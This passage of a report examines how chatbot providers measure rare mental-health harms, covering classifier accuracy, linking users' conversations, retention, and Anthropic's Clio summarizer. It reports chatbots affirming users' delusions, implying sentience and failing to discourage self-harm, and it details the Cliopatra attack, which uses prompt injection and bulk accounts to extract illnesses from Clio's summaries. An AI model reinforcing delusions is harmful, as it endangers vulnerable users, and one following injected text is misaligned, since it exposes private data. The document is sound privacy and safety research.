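Using synthetic conversations avoids exposing real users. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used language models to play ten invented users, each with an assigned level of suicide risk and a tendency to disclose it openly or indirectly. Six clinicians then rated 90 of these users' conversations with chatbots. Because each user's intended risk level is known in advance, missed cases are easy to spot. But simulated users tend to be too agreeable and may express distress in ways another language model would predict. Synthetic conversations are even less useful for measuring false alarms, which often come from harmless but unusual conversations that nobody would think to invent.

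### What OpenAI and Anthropic checked

For their main validation, Sharma and colleagues had one person rate 50 English feedback conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. They oversampled severe cases. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the person exactly on 74% of the ratings and came within one level on 96%.

That is decent agreement for a broad picture, but it cannot confirm the 0.076% rate of severe reality distortion potential. A moderate conversation that Opus rated severe still counts as agreement "within one level". Moderate ratings were about five times as common as severe ones, so if Opus rated one in ten truly moderate conversations as severe, these errors alone would make up about 0.04% of all conversations, more than half the published severe rate.

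The sample was also too small. Even if Opus had not wrongly rated any of the 50 conversations severe, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 6%. Under the statistical "rule of three", the error rate can still be as high as about 3/*n* when no errors are found in *n* cases. The study's error bars don't cover this uncertainty, because they reflect only the random choice of conversations. With 1.5 million conversations, those bars are very narrow whether or not the labels are right. The authors caution against treating their results as high-precision estimates.

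They tested the first-stage screen separately, on 5,000 feedback conversations. It kept almost 90% of those that the full classifier rated moderate or severe on any scale. No human judged these conversations, so the figure measures agreement between two Claude models, and a case that both missed would not lower it. The screen probably reduces false alarms, although they did not formally test this. It discarded about 93% of random traffic, so Opus could raise false alarms only on the remaining 7%, where severe reality distortion potential is about fourteen times as common as in the full sample.

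The checks on actualized harm were even more limited. The team adjusted its prompts until they worked on a handful of real examples, and argued that a classifier prone to false alarms would have flagged many false cases in the larger dataset. That argument rules out a very bad classifier, but not a moderately inaccurate one. If Opus wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless conversations among the 7,200 it checked, more than a third of its roughly 720 findings of actualized reality distortion would be false.

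OpenAI's October announcement gives no recall or specificity for the classifiers that identify users in crisis. The 71% to 77% agreement among its clinicians was about ChatGPT's replies, not users' mental states, and two psychiatrists can agree that a user is manic but disagree about how ChatGPT should reply. Even if the clinicians had been judging users' mental states, their agreement on selected difficult cases would not show how often the classifiers wrongly flag ordinary users.

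Anthropic and OpenAI limit validation of their classifiers partly to protect users' privacy. No one at Anthropic read the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample, and OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) also ran its classifiers on real conversations without human review. As a result, no one checked the flagged conversations for false alarms.

### Tests of detection accuracy

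The most relevant test comes from Slingshot AI, whose app Ash offers mental health support. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the model's labels and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model judged each conversation four times and flagged it if at least three judgments were positive. It caught all six cases and raised five false alarms, for a specificity of 99.2% (95% confidence interval 98.1% to 99.7%). Its recall was 100%, but with only six real cases, the interval runs from 54% to 100%.

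About 55% of the flags were correct, which is good enough for choosing conversations for clinicians to review. But one in a hundred conversations on Ash involved these risks. At a prevalence of 0.07%, the same specificity would make only about 8% of flags correct. The company also tested its own product, although the blind review and random sample make the design stronger than most.

Most other tests use collections in which harmful cases are common. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tested a classifier for delusion-related language on Reddit posts from a collection split evenly between delusion-related and other posts, and reported 94% precision and 88% recall. These scores imply that the classifier wrongly flagged between 2% and 6% of the other posts. At a prevalence of 0.07%, its precision would fall to between 1% and 3%. The labels were based on which forum each post came from, and two annotators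 who checked 100 posts agreed with those labels only 80% of the time.

*CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz et al., 2025) tested 15 models on 600 Reddit posts that mental health professionals had labeled for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, abuse and other crises. The best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, got the full set of labels right for 82% of the posts, and a vote among three leading models raised this to 84.5%. Only 28% of the labels were "no crisis", so the test is little help in estimating false alarms in ordinary traffic. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no answer for 14 posts because a content filter blocked them. A monitoring system that treated a blocked answer as "no crisis" would miss some of the most disturbing conversations.

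Delusions seem to be harder to detect than explicit statements about suicide. Moore and colleagues tested their classifier on 280 random messages, covering all 28 of their categories, and compared its labels with the majority view of three people. Its recall was 76%, its specificity 88% and its precision 39%. They built the tool to describe conversations already known to be harmful, which are probably harder to label than ordinary chats. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which uses a similar method for delusions alone, precision was 67% and recall 80% on users' messages.

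Newer models may do better than these, but human disagreement limits what any test can establish. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, three raters' agreement on users' messages was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When trained readers disagree about whether a message is delusional, the prevalence treated as true depends partly on who labels the messages. More labels would narrow the margin of error around one group's judgment but would not show which group is right.

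### Fiction, irony and language

Many false alarms probably come from people who don't mean what they write. A novelist may have ChatGPT play a prophet, and another user may joke about being the chosen one. Suppose that 2% of users write fiction in a given week and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them as delusional. These errors would add 0.1 percentage points to the flagged share, more than the true rate in the example.

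Moore's and Sharma's teams therefore told their models not to count role-play as a distorted belief. Moore's team needed many rounds of revision before the model could separate role-play from sincere statements, and it still recommends "healthy uncertainty" about proportions based on such labels. The team's classifier received each message with only the three before it, so it could miss a joke or a fictional premise from earlier in the conversation.

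Excluding fiction too strictly creates the opposite error, missing real cases, because some delusional spirals begin as fiction. One of Moore's participants started by discussing science fiction and came to believe they were a character with supernatural powers. Another, while writing a screenplay, fell in love with a character the chatbot played. In such cases, the user may never indicate when the story became a belief.

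People also hide what they mean. One Ash user had worked out a code of shapes and colors for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later used only the code, the app's safety classifier did not trigger, so anyone relying on it to count harms would have counted the conversation as harmless.

Classifiers may also perform differently across languages, and most of the evidence is in English. Moore's team excluded eight logs in other languages, Anthropic's human validation used only English conversations, and OpenAI's affective-use study reported only on English ones. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) offers a rare comparison across India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. One researcher labeled about 50 conversations per country, reading those in Urdu and Portuguese in translation. A classifier that sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal use was right 94% of the time for India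 and 84% for Nigeria. The samples are too small to support firm conclusions about any one country, and the task is easier than recognizing a delusion.

For rare harms, even tiny differences in specificity between languages could be misleading. If specificity were 99.9% in English and 99.7% in Portuguese, and the true prevalence were 0.07% in both, the classifier would flag 0.16% of English speakers and 0.36% of Portuguese speakers. A provider could easily conclude that its Portuguese-speaking users were in worse mental health.

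### When the classifier changes

A provider that is uncertain of its absolute numbers can still track whether they rise or fall, as long as the classifier's error rates stay the same. But providers regularly replace their models and revise their definitions, which can change those rates. In the earlier example, an upgrade that raised specificity from 99.90% to 99.93% would reduce the flagged share by 18% without any change in users.

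Ash's figures show how large such a break can be. The language model flagged 576 of 10,000 conversations for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm in September 2025, and 224 of another 10,000 in December. But a flag required only one positive judgment out of four in September, and three in December. Under the December rule, the September count would have been 258, and the drop would have been 13% instead of 61%. Most of the apparent drop therefore came from the new threshold.

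Replacing one capable model with another can have a similar effect. *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026) compared three language models using the same recordings and detailed instructions. Any two models agreed 84% to 86% of the time on whether a delusion was present, but only 48% to 58% of the time on how the person had acted in response. A measure of actual harm would therefore be even more sensitive to the choice of model.

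Pinterest keeps using a fixed version of its labeling model where possible and records which model, prompt and policy produced each label. When a figure jumps, Pinterest labels the same items again and has experts check the most influential ones before accepting the change as real. It also periodically relabels older content under the new rules, so the whole series uses one definition. A chatbot provider could do the same only if it kept old conversations. Deleting them after a month or two protects users, but it also prevents the provider from using them to check whether a later rise came from the users or from the classifier.

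## Detecting harm that builds up over many conversations

One person who donated chat logs to Moore and colleagues first asked a chatbot for career advice. Later this person used it mainly to think through romance and spiritual life, and then started planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. A classifier given only the career conversations would have flagged nothing, and it could have classified the wedding plans as role-play if it were given only those. A delusional spiral is a change in what someone believes, so detecting one often requires comparing conversations from different days.

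Sharma's team could not make that comparison in its study of Claude because, as they write, "privacy restrictions limit us to analyzing single chat transcripts". They were interested in every way a chatbot might disempower people, but this restriction led them to settle on "situational" disempowerment. They chose vulnerability, attachment and the other amplifying factors partly because a single transcript can reveal them. They also argue that small distortions compound, because someone who acts on false beliefs may end up in circumstances shaped by those beliefs, but their data cannot show whether this happens.

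### What the donated logs add

Moore's 19 logs contain 4,761 conversations, with a median length of 14 messages. Five participants supplied one conversation each, the longest of these with 1,302 messages, while another participant supplied 984 conversations. Being limited to a single transcript would therefore matter little for some participants and a great deal for others. The 11 logs with usable dates span 346 to 1,006 days, though the spiral may have lasted for only part of that time.

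Most of what these users wrote was not delusional. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, which analyzes almost the same set of messages, a language model labeled 15.3% of users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. For Moore's categories, a model scored each match from 0 to 10, and the researchers usually counted scores of 7 or more but required at least 9 for categories involving harm. The models in both studies saw only a few messages at a time, so the researchers considered the longer history only afterwards, when they analyzed the order of the labels.

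Moore's team found that a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. In the three messages after a user expressed such interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. These are correlations, so romantic talk may keep people chatting, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to express romantic interest.

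*The Dynamics of Delusion* estimates the user's influence and the chatbot's separately. In its statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional, and this effect fades with every turn. The user's effect on the chatbot was strong but halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user started out weaker and took 0.8 turns to halve. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages lasted longest, taking 2.5 turns to halve. Because delusional messages came close together, their effects added up. The model fitted the data significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user.

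This is evidence of a feedback loop, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. The method tests whether one side's messages help predict the other's, and something outside the chat, such as a sleepless week, could drive both. It also measured how long influence lasts within conversations, so it doesn't show how a belief survives from one conversation to the next.

Chatbots may also behave worse as a conversation gets longer. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from 18 of the donated logs to newer models. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with a short excerpt and 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added. A provider that tests its model only on short excerpts could underestimate the problem.

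The donated logs can't show how common any of this is. Moore's team recruited through a support group, public announcements and journalists, and excluded logs without signs of delusion. One participant wrote or received almost a third of all the messages, so percentages of messages depend heavily on that person. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who had been through such spirals, including many of Moore's participants. Those participants' accounts matched their logs, which makes the cases more credible but doesn't show that they are typical.

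For monitoring, the bigger gap is the lack of a comparison group. Nobody has published the same measurements for heavy users who stayed well, so it's unclear which patterns distinguish a spiral from an ordinary long friendship with a chatbot. Moore's team warns against using its categories to separate delusional logs from others.

### Following users over time

A provider can make that comparison because it has the conversations of people who stayed well. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab took an early step in March 2025 with *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, which linked automated labels to individual users. They studied emotional use of ChatGPT's voice mode, not delusions. They used 25 classifiers to detect signs such as loneliness, dependence or the chatbot's use of pet names. The classifiers produced about 36 million classifications from more than 3 million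 conversations.

The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. They sent both groups a short survey and received 4,076 replies. The conversation labels and survey replies carried users' internal identifiers, so the researchers could compare the two for about 400 people. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with emotional signs. The researchers stored only the labels, not the conversations.

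For about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the team calculated the share of each person's conversations that triggered each classifier. Most users triggered most classifiers rarely or never, but a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. For users with at least 14 days of use, the team then fitted a straight line to each person's daily share over up to three months. Most users had a flat or falling trend, but a small group had a rising one. A study of single conversations would miss that group. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those users' lives had caused the rise.

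To learn more about individual users, the two organizations ran a 28-day trial with volunteers who agreed to have their individual data analyzed. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished. Participants who spent more time using ChatGPT tended to socialize less by the end (a correlation of −0.22). Those who socialized less at the start also used it slightly more, so each may influence the other. Consent solved much of the privacy problem in this trial, but it would not work as easily for studying rare harms. At the 0.07% rate OpenAI later reported, a study that needed 100 people with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week would have to recruit about 143,000.

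OpenAI published the classifiers, and Steven Adler later ran them on Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. According to Futurism, they labeled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. These figures would be more useful alongside the same figures for ordinary conversations of similar length.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which carry some information from one conversation to the next. OpenAI reported that in its tests of risks that emerged across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, but it did not give the starting rates. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes that carry over into later conversations. They do not cover delusions, and OpenAI mentions only biology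 and cybersecurity as possible extensions.

### What linking can gain

Linking the labels from each user's conversations can make a weak classifier useful. Suppose a classifier catches 30% of affected conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Suppose also that every user has 20 conversations, that 0.07% of users are in a delusional spiral, and that the spiral shows in 10 of each affected user's conversations. If the provider looks at each conversation separately, only about 2% of the conversations it flags are real cases.

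Now suppose the provider counts hits for each user. If the classifier's errors are independent, an unaffected user has a 9.5% chance of at least one false hit (1 − 0.995²⁰), and an affected user has a 97% chance of at least one hit. But unaffected users outnumber affected ones by more than 1,400 to one, so if the provider flagged everyone with a single hit, nearly everyone flagged would be unaffected. The table shows how the results change for a million users, 700 of them affected, as the provider requires more hits before flagging someone.

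| Hits required | Affected users flagged | Unaffected users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 681 | 95,323 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 600 | 4,471 | 12% |
| 3 | 440 | 134 | 77% |
| 4 | 255 | 3 | 99% |

If the provider requires three hits, precision rises to 77% because an unaffected user has only about a 0.013% chance of three false hits. The provider still finds 63% of affected users because the classifier has ten conversations in which it could detect each user's spiral. The provider can apply this rule only if it knows which conversations came from the same person.

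However, a fixed threshold for the number of flagged conversations is unfair to heavy users. Someone with 200 harmless conversations would have an 8% chance of having at least three flagged. The OpenAI and MIT team avoided this by using the share of each person's conversations that were flagged, but this can miss a spiral in someone who also uses the chatbot all day for work, because the work conversations lower the share.

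### When the errors are not independent

The table assumes that one false hit doesn't make another more likely for the same user. This is clearly wrong for a novelist whose main character is a prophet. If the classifier mistakes Monday's chapter for a delusion, it will probably make the same mistake with Tuesday's.

Suppose that one user in 1,000 is such a novelist, and that the classifier wrongly flags 20% of their conversations but makes slightly fewer errors on everyone else, so that overall specificity stays at 99.5%. About 79% of the novelists would then reach three hits, which would add almost 800 false alarms per million users and lower precision from 77% to about a third. Requiring four hits would not solve the problem, because most of the novelists would still reach the threshold. Precision would be about 30%, and the provider would find only 255 of the 700 affected users.

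Novelists are the simplest case. *The Dynamics of Delusion* warns that classifiers may misread religious, figurative or culturally grounded statements, and a devout user may make such statements every day. Missed cases can also be concentrated among certain users. If the classifier caught 60% of affected conversations for half the affected users and none for the other half, its average recall would still be 30%, but the three-hit rule would find about 49% of affected users instead of 63%. The users it missed might all write in the same language or use the same kind of private code.

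Ordinary validation would not reveal whether errors cluster in the same people's conversations. If staff checked 10,000 harmless conversations from 10,000 different people, they would measure a specificity of about 99.5% with or without the novelists. To find out, they would have to read many conversations from the same person, which is much more intrusive than reading one conversation each from many people.

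Changes in the frequency of hits could help distinguish novelists from people in a spiral. A novelist's hits might stay steady for months, while those of someone in a spiral should become more frequent. But a novelist's hits would also rise at the start of a new book, and some of Moore's participants began with fiction and came to believe it. No one has yet shown that a trend in hits can separate these groups.

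### What the provider has to keep

The most obvious drawback of linking conversations is longer retention, since a provider can't compare this month's conversations with last spring's unless it has saved something from the earlier ones. Saving the text itself exposes the most, and the text becomes harder to anonymize as it accumulates. Partly for this reason, *DelusionEval* limited its main test to excerpts of up to 20 messages. It could not reliably remove identifying details from longer histories and did not release them.

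Keeping only labels is much less intrusive than keeping the text of messages. The statistical model in *The Dynamics of Delusion* needs only a yes-or-no label for each message, in order, and the paper suggests that similar methods could reduce how much raw text a provider has to expose. Someone still has to run a classifier on the text first, but the provider can then delete the text.

A company may keep a user's risk score longer than the evidence for it. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the conversation for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. This rule covers policy violations, not signs of distress, but a mental health score kept on the same terms could outlast the conversation by five years. Once the conversation was deleted, neither the user nor the company could check whether the classifier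 had mistaken fiction for real distress.

A score kept on someone for years can also do more damage than a label on one conversation. *The Dynamics of Delusion* warns that automated labels could stigmatize people or lead to unjustified account restrictions, and that others could use similar methods to find and exploit vulnerable users. The researchers consider their classifier unfit for screening the public or automated enforcement.

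Any formal privacy guarantee also has to cover the person's whole history instead of one conversation, which requires more noise in the published result.

A provider that only wants to count affected users can limit these drawbacks by linking each user's conversations for a short time. It could store labels under random codes instead of account names, then replace the codes every month and delete the old ones. A month is long enough to capture a spiral like Brooks's, which lasted around three weeks according to Fortune (2025), unless it runs across two periods. A spiral that developed over a year would be split among twelve unconnected codes, and the provider might see twelve people with one or two flags each.

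## How Clio summarizes conversations and how its protections failed a test

Labels can only be used to count harms that somebody has already defined. To find other harms, Anthropic built Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations"), which groups a large sample of conversations and writes a short summary of each group. Staff read the summaries instead of the conversations. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explained the design and reported a test in which no private information reached the final summaries. In March 2026, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz reported in *CLIOPATRA* that they had recovered the illnesses of invented patients from summaries produced by a copy of Clio.

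### From a conversation to a group summary

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. Analysts can narrow the sample by having a small model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it concerns US politics. In the 2024 version, the same model, Claude 3 Haiku, then summarizes each remaining conversation in at most two sentences by answering a question the analysts have chosen, such as what the user asked for overall. The model is instructed to leave out names, locations, all other proper nouns, phone numbers and email addresses.

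Suppose a user in Leeds tells Claude that the neighbors are passing messages about them by switching porch lights on and off. Clio's description might say that the user asked for help decoding signals in their neighbors' lights. It would omit Leeds and the neighbors' names but keep the belief. Clio can also record simpler attributes, such as the language, the number of turns, or a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is.

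Next, a separate model turns each description into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then divides the embeddings into *k* groups. It starts with *k* provisional centers, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its embeddings, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. There can be thousands of groups. Anthropic keeps the exact number secret because people who abuse Claude could use it to work out how much coordinated activity they could carry out before Clio put it in a separate group.

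Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts. For each remaining group, a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random descriptions from the group and 50 similar ones from just outside it. It then writes a group name of up to ten words and a two-sentence summary, again with instructions to omit private information. The porch-light conversation might go in a group called "Interpret everyday events as signs of surveillance".

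Finally, a model grades the privacy of each summary from 1 to 5. A 1 means the text could identify one or a few people, a 3 means it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people, and a 5 means it contains no identifying details. Clio removes the groups graded 1 or 2. Analysts can browse the rest as a map or as a tree, with broad categories divided into narrower ones. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations, so a provider could afford to repeat the analysis often.

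### What grouping finds that labels miss

A classifier usually judges one conversation at a time, so it can miss patterns that appear only across many. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a blog post that accompanied the paper, describes a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but Clio put the conversations in one large group, and Anthropic investigated and removed the accounts.

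Grouping can also expose a classifier's systematic mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers had often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation, and had wrongly flagged job seekers' résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

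A provider could use the same comparison to discover that its delusion classifier keeps flagging novelists, without anyone reading their fiction. But the concern scores also came from a Claude model, and the researchers treated them as correct, so the comparison could not reveal any mistake that the model and the classifiers shared.

The results also depend on the question the analysts choose. If Clio had described Allan Brooks's conversation by its overall request, k-means would probably have grouped it with other mathematics conversations, far from the porch-light conversation. A question about how the chatbot responded to the user's claims would have been more likely to separate his case from ordinary algebra.

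The outside research groups in Anthropic's 2026 pilot also used Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic reported that a poorly phrased question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's staff revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups tested theirs on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked well there still produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

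Rare harms are harder to detect because Clio discards small groups. At the 0.076% rate that Sharma's team measured, a run of 250,000 conversations would include about 190 with severe reality distortion potential. If the minimum group size were 50 and these conversations were split evenly among four themes, every theme would fall below the minimum, and k-means might scatter them even more widely. Sharma's team avoided this by selecting the relevant conversations first and grouping only those. A new kind of harm that has affected only three people would still not show up.

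A provider can publish a rate for something too rare to summarize. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimated from 250,000 conversations that requests violating its election rules made up about 0.002% of US conversations. That is at most about five conversations in the sample, so one wrong label would change the rate by at least a fifth. The rate also doesn't show what a new harm looks like.

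For safety investigations, Anthropic uses a version of Clio without the minimum group size or the privacy grader. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that staff can link these results to individual accounts, and that only a small number of authorized employees can see them. Because this version lacks the protections that would hide small groups of people, it can reveal a pattern that appears in only a few conversations.

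### How Anthropic tested Clio

Reviewers compared 200 conversations with Clio's descriptions of them and judged 96% of the descriptions accurate. Most of the inaccurate descriptions were of long conversations on several subjects. They left out some subjects but tended to keep the more harmful requests. This weakness matters for delusional spirals, which are often long. The reviewers also checked 183 groups of conversations and found that about 3% of the conversations in each did not clearly belong there.

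The team then tested the whole pipeline on 19,476 conversations that Claude had written on known subjects in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set, which covered harmful or unethical subjects, accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which affected both the test conversations and the descriptions. Sorting conversations by subject is also easier than telling whether a user is expressing a sincere delusion or writing a story.

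To test privacy, Clio's developers ran the grader on 5,000 real conversations at three stages. It gave a 1 or 2 to about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the descriptions and none of the group summaries, nearly all of which scored 5. They also checked the grader on 1,237 summaries, after adding invented private details such as names, addresses and financial information to about half of them. The grader classified 98% of these summaries correctly.

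The absence of leaks in the group summaries is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper's cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per group, and at that size 5,000 conversations would make only 50 groups. By the rule of three, finding no leaks in 50 groups is compatible with leaks in up to 6% of them. The test also used ordinary conversations, in which no one was trying to extract information.

Tamkin and colleagues offer no formal privacy guarantee for Clio. They write that differential privacy and k-anonymity are difficult to apply because Clio produces "rich textual descriptions". Removing one conversation changes a count of conversations by at most one, so a provider can work out how much noise would hide the change. But removing that conversation could change any word of a summary. Clio instead relies on four layers of protection, each meant to catch what the others miss. One is the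 minimum group size, and the other three are language models following instructions. But they acknowledge that the models' failures may be correlated.

### Why a minimum group size can fail

The minimum group size follows the logic of *k-anonymity*, a rule that releases information only about groups of at least *k* people. In a k-anonymous table, every row matches at least *k* − 1 others on the details that could identify someone, so a reader can't tell which row belongs to whom. Clio's version is looser because its summary of 50 conversations can mention a detail that appeared in only one of them.

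Both versions have a known weakness because the rule counts the members of a group but doesn't check whether they are independent. If *k* is 50 and one person controls 49 of the accounts, that person knows what those accounts contributed, so anything else in the summary must have come from the only real member. Even if the summary contains no personal details, its publication shows that a fiftieth conversation on the subject exists.

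A higher minimum makes this attack harder but doesn't prevent it, since an attacker facing a minimum of 500 needs 499 conversations. Requiring many different accounts also makes it harder, but Tamkin and colleagues found networks of automated accounts on Claude.ai, so some people can evidently create accounts in bulk.

### The Cliopatra attack

Annamalai and colleagues combined this weakness with prompt injection, in which a language model treats text it is supposed to analyze as instructions. Their attacker is an outsider who can open accounts, talk to the chatbot and read the published group summaries, but cannot see anyone else's conversations. The attacker wants to learn a target's illness and already knows the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, perhaps from social media or a mutual friend. The attacker also knows the minimum group size, which the researchers set at 50 because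 the smallest group visible in the Clio paper had 51 conversations. If the company keeps the summaries internal, the attack only works with an employee who reads them.

The researchers rebuilt Clio from its published description, using Claude 3 Haiku for the descriptions and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the summaries because the original summarizer was no longer available. They took 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and added one medical conversation that Claude had written for a fictional patient with one of 47 diseases. Then they added the attacker's conversations, ran the system and tried to identify the disease from the summaries. They repeated this for 100 patients.

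Some of these illnesses are easy to guess from a symptom, so the researchers also measured how often an attacker could guess correctly without Clio. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received each patient's age, gender and one symptom, along with the list of diseases, and guessed correctly for 22% of patients. The attack using Clio's summaries identified the disease for 39% of patients.

The attack works only if Clio's protections fail at two points. First, the description of the target's conversation has to mention the illness, which happened for 49% of patients even though the model had instructions to omit identifying information. Second, k-means has to group that conversation with the attacker's, which happened for 43%. If these failures were independent, both would occur for about 21 patients in 100. If the attacker guessed correctly for 22% of the other 79, the total would be 38, close to the 39 that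 the researchers found. So the summaries probably revealed the illness of about one patient in five.

The attacker could also tell which answers came from a summary and which were guesses. When the attacker did not guess, every illness named was correct. The attacker could therefore be confident in those answers, which makes the leak more harmful than a 39% success rate suggests.

The researchers repeated the test with three families of openly available models and with an attacker who knew five symptoms. The five-symptom tests used new patients and a simpler search of the summaries, so the two columns of success rates are not exactly comparable.

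| Models used to run the copy of Clio | Descriptions that retained the illness | Illness identified, one symptom known | Illness identified, five symptoms known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 49% | 39% | 63% |
| Llama 3 | 51% | 42% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 | 39% | 44% | 71% |
| Qwen 3 | 73% | 81% | 93% |
| None (guessing only) | – | 22% | 50% |

Claude did best in the one-symptom test, perhaps because Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. Another provider that copied the published design but used a different model could protect users' privacy much less well, and would not learn this from Anthropic's tests.

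### Why the privacy grader missed the leaks

The researchers left the privacy grader out of the main experiments and tested it separately on 205 group summaries from which the attack had extracted an illness. The grader rejected none of them and gave more than half a 5, the best possible grade. Replacing the grader with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for all four model families made no difference.

The grader's explanations cited the absence of names and locations and the generic symptoms and conditions. Taken alone, each summary could often have described thousands of people. It was revealing only because the attacker knew that all the other conversations in the group were their own, which the grader could not detect from the text. The grader's 98% score in Anthropic's test came from summaries with private details inserted into them, so it did not measure performance on this kind of leak.

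A stricter filter for personal details would probably not be enough either. When the researchers changed the attack to keep age and gender out of most summaries, it identified 64% of illnesses with Claude models, compared with 63% for the ordinary version. A human reviewer who sees only the summary would face the same difficulty as the grader. A reviewer who could also see which accounts were in the group might notice nearly identical conversations from 49 of them, and software could check for this automatically. Annamalai and colleagues expect that attackers could evade this check by rewording their conversations.

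### Whether it would work against Anthropic

The researchers attacked only their own copy of Clio, using invented patients, so they did not show that anyone has extracted information from the real system. They reported the problem to Clio's developers, who questioned how feasible the threat model was but acknowledged the overall risk from such attacks. The developers said they were exploring better filters for sensitive content in both the descriptions and the summaries, and tighter limits on access. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee. In their tests, the attack was much less successful against Urania, a system with differential privacy that one of them, Peter Kairouz, helped develop.

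The attack was much less successful in larger runs. With Claude models and five known symptoms, it identified 63% of illnesses in runs of 1,000 conversations, 54% in runs of 10,000 and 52% in runs of 100,000, compared with 50% for guessing alone. At the largest size, the summaries helped the attacker identify the illnesses of only two more patients out of 100. The researchers kept the average group at 50 conversations, so a larger run had many more groups, and the target was less likely to land in the same one as the attacker's conversations. They argue that privacy should protect the worst-off user and that even a few such leaks are a serious breach. However, the attack handles one target at a time, and few attackers would go to this trouble for so small a gain.

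Sampling also makes the attack harder. If Anthropic included one conversation in 100, the target's conversation would be missing from 99 runs out of 100. The attacker would have to insert about 4,900 conversations for 49 to be included on average. They could keep trying, since they would recognize a success, but Anthropic would more easily notice thousands of similar conversations.

In his blog post *Research highlight*, privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines says he had thought Clio sounded "relatively reasonable" when it came out, and he accepts that it may not need differential privacy in practice. When he wrote the post, he understood that Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly, assumed that it had decent internal security, and expected sampling to reduce the risk further. But he objects that the Clio paper's privacy analysis doesn't rely on any of these conditions. The paper presents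 the design as private in itself, which suggests that another company could safely use it under looser ones.

Desfontaines adds that researchers have known for decades that k-anonymity is vulnerable to attackers who add their own records, yet the Clio paper did not consider this. Cryptographers would not take a new protocol seriously if its designers did not say which attackers it could withstand, and he wants the same standard for systems that claim to preserve privacy. He sells advice on such systems, so he has an interest in higher standards, but the experiments support his point. Anthropic's tests looked for accidental leaks and did not cover the kind of attack that succeeded.

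The defense that Clio's results stay inside the company has since weakened. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly released the grouped data from its pilot with outside researchers. Anthropic reports that staff first reviewed every group by hand. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the shared data, and Anthropic wrote a threat model for everything it releases. These checks apply to the output, and Anthropic mentions no change in its announcement to how the tool forms or summarizes groups. Each run covered about 250,000 conversations, more than the largest run in the Cliopatra tests, which should make this attack less effective.

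Studies of psychological harm are likely to be smaller. Sharma's team had only about 7,200 conversations to group for reality distortion, which is in the range where Annamalai and colleagues consider Clio's design inherently unsafe. An attacker would still have needed to guess that the study was happening, get their conversations into the sample and make them look harmful enough to pass the screening. If a provider published such groups every month, the attacker would no longer have to guess when to try.

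## How differential privacy works for counts of rare harms

Differential privacy is much easier to apply to counts than to written summaries like Clio's, because a provider can protect a count by adding a small random number. When the provider adds it to a total computed from everyone's data, the loss of accuracy is often negligible, even for rare harms. The loss becomes serious when the provider publishes often, protects many conversations per person, or never collects the true answers.

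### What the guarantee limits

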